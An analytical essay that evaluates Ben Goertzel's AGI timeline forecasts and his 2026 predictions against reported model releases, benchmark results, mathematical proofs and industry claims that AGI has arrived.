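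Others have held their dates for longer. Kurzweil has said 2029 since 2005. Shane Legg of DeepMind gave even odds of AGI by 2028, a forecast that was already more than a decade old when he repeated it in the autumn of 2023, according to Al-Sibai in *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts*. On the measure used above, both men have r = 0 over those periods, and neither relied on a separate timetable for a world in which people tried harder.

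By late 2026, several prominent forecasters had dates as early as Goertzel's or earlier. *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* (Hunt, 2026) reported in October that the head of Google DeepMind had shortened his estimate from between three and five years to between two and three, which points to 2028 or 2029. According to *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, to start in 2027. Goertzel's date has barely changed since early 2024, so the other forecasts have moved closer to his. That makes 2029 a respectable forecast, but it doesn't improve his earlier ones.

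The clearest disagreement comes from a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the panel's median date for AGI was 2050. The panel's definition of AGI is strict, requiring that the AI outperform top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

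The definition explains part of the gap, but perhaps not much. Goertzel's own standard has no limit on cost, which makes it easier to meet. But he thinks machines could take over most jobs without being AGI. If so, a test of paid work should be easier to pass than his, even if it requires the skill of top experts. He should then expect AI to pass it well before 2050.

The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before the most recent models appeared. Todd also found that the experts had underestimated recent progress, and that superforecasters had underestimated it even more. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. What they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. If the three years that Goertzel, who also runs a company, gave in May 2026 stretched in the same proportion, AGI would arrive between 2029 and 2035, though a pattern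 drawn from six-month promises may not hold over years. Even 2035 is 15 years earlier than the panel's median.

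## His predictions for 2026 and the claim that AGI has arrived

On 26 January 2026, the technology news site IT Brief UK published an article of nine predictions by Goertzel for the year. The last item was his guess that AGI would arrive in 2027–28. The predictions for 2026 had just over eleven months to come true, and 25 days remain.

| Subject | What he expected in 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
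| Assistants | Lasting memory of the user's goals, tracking of long projects, independent action | Met, on a generous reading |
| Art | Music and pictures that surprise the system's own builders | Too vague |
| Business analysis | Answers about company data that users can stake decisions on | Open, evidence mixed |
| Mathematics | Contributions to old unsolved problems, possibly the Millennium Prize problems | Met |
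| Animation | Short clips joined into cohesive long films | Too vague |
| Governance | Agents "genuinely assisting" with management | Too vague |
| Robots | Humanoids that get around homes, offices and public places and do simple tasks | Open, likely to miss |
| Translation | "Real progress" for neglected languages | Too vague |
| AGI | "Possible, not probable" in 2026; best guess 2027–28 | Open |

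The vague predictions set no threshold for success. An agent that drafts board minutes would count as assisting with management, and any improvement in translating a minority language would count as progress. Goertzel could have named an unwritten language and a target error rate. His animation prediction started from the eight-second clips of Google's Veo 3, but he gave no target length and no way to judge whether software had joined clips "artfully". OpenAI had abandoned video generation by the spring, according to Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. That removed one large competitor but doesn't show how much progress the others made.

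Surprising the builders is also a weak test for art, since programs surprise programmers every day, often through bugs. The earlier Lovelace Test, devised by Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, is stricter because a machine passes only if it originates something its designers cannot explain by its design. Goertzel probably wouldn't claim success here, because in May he told Shapira that LLMs only recombine their training material "in a shallow way".

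The verdict on assistants is generous, because Goertzel had promised a "genuine cognitive architecture" as well as a list of functions, and he regards memory added to a finished LLM as a workaround. The products do cover the main functions on his list. In January, he complained that ChatGPT had no memory of last week's conversation. By May, he told Shapira that Claude could carry material between sessions and that OpenAI's product could too, though it was "a little flaky about it". In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, describes as working across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs and carrying out multi-step tasks.

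### Mathematics

Goertzel expected AI to contribute to longstanding open problems, and thought it might make progress on the Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these seven problems, six of which were unsolved in January.

OpenAI's disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry had already met the first part in May. On 8 September the company published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science (September 2026), in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that a smooth flow under a smooth outside force can "blow up", reaching infinite speed. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a heavily AI-assisted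 proof that blow-up needs no outside force, as Terence Tao (November 2026) described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread, also appeared that month.

Goertzel was right, and if anything too cautious. He allowed for progress on problems of this kind, and within the year AI had helped to solve two of the six. He deserves little extra credit for the Millennium problems, though, because he said only "possibly" and would not have been wrong if nothing had happened.

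People still dispute how much of the Navier–Stokes work was the machine's own. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. Even if Buckmaster is right, 10,000 agents turned the method into a complete proof, a far larger contribution than Goertzel predicted.

### Reliability

For business analysis, Goertzel predicted systems that would "know what they know and, crucially, know what they don't know". The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures something close to this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. To get a model's "hallucination rate", the firm takes the questions the model didn't answer correctly and calculates the share on which it guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know. The first figure below is from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model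 in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), and the others are from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026).

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

What this means for a user depends on how much the model knows. If it answers a share *a* of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate *h*, then the share of its answers that are wrong is

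(1 − a)h / [a + (1 − a)h].

Suppose two models both answer 60% of the questions correctly, but the first has a rate of 59% and the second a rate of 4%. Then 28% of the first model's answers are wrong, compared with fewer than 3% of the second's. The first model's answers need to be checked before anyone bases a decision on them. A low rate isn't enough by itself, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

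So at least one model is fairly good at detecting gaps in its knowledge, though some of the most capable ones are not. But Goertzel predicted only reliable reasoning about a company's own data, with symbolic tools doing the calculation. A model given the accounts needs to recall less and reason more. OpenAI's results for the first Astra cover work a little closer to that. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer software, according to the AGI Society. That is useful with supervision but well short of the reliability he described.

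### Robots

Goertzel expected humanoid robots to fetch things, open doors and move "without confusion" through homes, offices and public spaces that nobody had arranged for machines. He ruled out robot butlers and a robot in every home by the end of the year.

The best results of the autumn come from elsewhere. Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks that required controlling a simulated humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts.

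Goertzel wrote that 2026 would substantially narrow the gap between factories and messy human surroundings. Success on a production line, a controlled setting where the same parts keep arriving, does nothing to narrow that gap, and a simulation has no pets or loose rugs. Even a robot with a 96% success rate would be a nuisance in a home. If it did 20 jobs a day and its failures were independent, it would get through a whole day without a failure only 44% of the time (0.96²⁰).

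Progress in robotics has been real, so his fallback wording, "some substantial steps forward", is safe. His specific prediction will probably miss.

### Huang's and Brockman's claims

Goertzel wrote that if AGI did arrive in 2026, everything else on his list would become a footnote. Two industry leaders say it has. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Over the following weekend, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived".

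Brockman's other statements were less definite than his slogan. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he expected the previous model, Astra or the next one to cross "most people's AGI threshold". At the launch, he told reporters that he thought OpenAI had reached AGI but that they should decide for themselves, according to The Next Web (2026), and OpenAI's official account did not use the term. The company's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Brockman did not try to show that Astra met that definition.

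Huang's statement is weaker evidence. Fortune (2026) counted it as his third declaration of AGI, and the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to make it. Huang does, because Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use.

The AGI Society, which Goertzel chairs, pointed out in its 10 September comparison of Astra with proposed tests that neither man had specified a definition or a test. Astra's most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which a player must work out the goal without instructions. It scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when software preserved its reasoning between requests. On 96% of the levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the number of actions matters because it measures how much experience a player needs to learn,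 whereas most benchmarks measure only how much computing the answer took.

Even so, ARC Prize, which runs the test, said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". In the same Information Age article, the computer scientist Toby Walsh said that the test measures only part of human intelligence and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI.

Other tests on the Society's list require a body. Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Goertzel's own proposal, the robot student test, requires a robot to enrol at a university, attend classes as people do and earn a degree. Passing the written exams, which a chatbot could attempt, is the easier part. Judging by this autumn's robot results, no machine looks close to passing either test. But a person who could not walk or carry a cup would still be generally intelligent, so a machine's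 failure would be only weak evidence that it lacks general intelligence.

The Society also warned against pooling the achievements of different systems. An internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra found the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. This is a fair objection to Huang, whose claim followed Astra's release, but it matters less for Goertzel's forecasts, which don't require the first AGI to be on sale.

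Some scholars think AGI arrived earlier. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that "We got AGI when we started to have language". He argues that predicting text requires so much knowledge of the world that a model which masters it can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises a group of academics' point that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than LLMs already supply. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet first. But how a system learned does not matter for a forecast of human-level ability, which is only about what the system can do.

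### What Goertzel thinks is missing

Goertzel has not accepted the claim that AGI has arrived. He told Musser that Astra, which he had been using, did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it worked faster, and that it still lacked a creative spark. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, posted on his Substack, Eurykosmotron, on 14 September, Goertzel (2026) wrote that people in the field had always expected public alarm once the technology came "close enough to human-level generality", and added, "Well, here we are." He was describing the technology as close to human level, without claiming that it had reached it. He told Info-Tech Research Group that he doesn't place much stock in benchmark scores, so they are unlikely to change his mind.

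In May, four months before Astra, he had given Shapira his fullest account of what was missing: continual learning, grounding, memory and creativity.

Continual learning means that a system keeps changing as it is used, much as a brain learns while it acts. An LLM's developer instead trains it, freezes its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and sells the frozen version. Further training changes the same weights that hold older skills, so the network can lose an old ability while gaining a new one, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Goertzel doubts that more computing power will solve this without better learning algorithms. Astra's results don't show that he is wrong, because a model can learn the rules of a game by keeping notes, without changing its weights.

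They do weaken his point about grounding, by which he means tying reasoning to observed reality. Although the environments in ARC-AGI-3 are small and artificial, Astra had to learn their unfamiliar rules by observation, which meant exploring, forming a theory of how each environment worked and testing it by acting.

The same test gives some support to his view on memory. Astra's score rose 37 points when it could keep its earlier reasoning, so poor memory was holding it back. But a fairly simple addition fixed the problem, at least within a game, whereas he had told Shapira that such additions don't go far enough.

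Creativity is the hardest to judge. Goertzel thinks the companies neglect it because they can automate much of the economy without it. In May he called LLMs derivative, without exempting mathematics. That is hard to reconcile with the mathematics of 2026, since people had been recombining the known methods for decades without solving these problems. He can reply that mathematics is a special case. As he explained to Shapira, the software lets a model propose steps and a formal checker reject the bad ones, and nothing similar exists for a new style of music or a new scientific question. That defence is reasonable, but it narrows the claim he made in May.

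### How the answer changes the scores

The table takes Astra's release as the date of arrival for anyone who accepts the claim.

| Forecast | If AGI arrived in September 2026 | If it has not arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 2009: 80% by June 2029, even without funding | Met, with a Brier score of 0.04 | Open |
| August 2018: within ten years | Met, almost two years early | Open |
| Early 2024: 2027 to 2032 | Came about four months before the range | Open |
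| Autumn 2024: late 2027 to late 2029 | Came about a year before the range | Open |
| 2025: 2026 to 2028 | Met, within the range | Open |
| January 2026: best guess 2027–28 | Came about four months early | Open |
| May 2026: about 2029, perhaps 2027 | Came more than two years before the central date | Open |

The "yes" column contains no misses, because an event only has to happen by its target date to count. Most of his recent dates would still have been slightly too late, and the newest would have been further off than his January guess. That would be unusual for him, since his early forecasts were years too early. His "possible, not probable" forecast for 2026 would not be refuted either, because unlikely events sometimes happen.

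All of these forecasts are best judged open, though the 2018 one is a close call. Someone could reasonably hold that Astra meets the ordinary standard Goertzel used in 2018 but fails the stricter one he set in 2024, so that the 2018 forecast has been met and the later ones remain open. Even the 2018 standard is doubtful, because a capable person can go on learning a job for years and Astra has not been shown to do this.

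If Astra is AGI, that counts more against Goertzel's theory than against his dates, because a company that bet on LLMs got there first and Hyperon was not needed. In January he wrote that continued scaling of current LLMs "likely won't deliver this breakthrough". Brockman said the opposite in the spring, telling Big Technology that the debate about how far text models could go was over and that "it is going to go to AGI".

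Goertzel could fairly reply that LLMs already depend on other methods. He told Shapira that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, relied on about 600,000 lines of additional software. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra wrote compact symbolic descriptions of each environment for its own use, recording positions, lengths and what each control did. Marcus, who has long argued for combining neural networks with symbolic methods, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

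It also vindicates Goertzel's view that scaling was not enough if OpenAI's engineers built in a separate system for handling symbols. If the model instead learned to use symbols in training, then scaling produced what he thought somebody would have to add. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell yet which happened because, as Marcus complained, outsiders don't know much about how Astra works.
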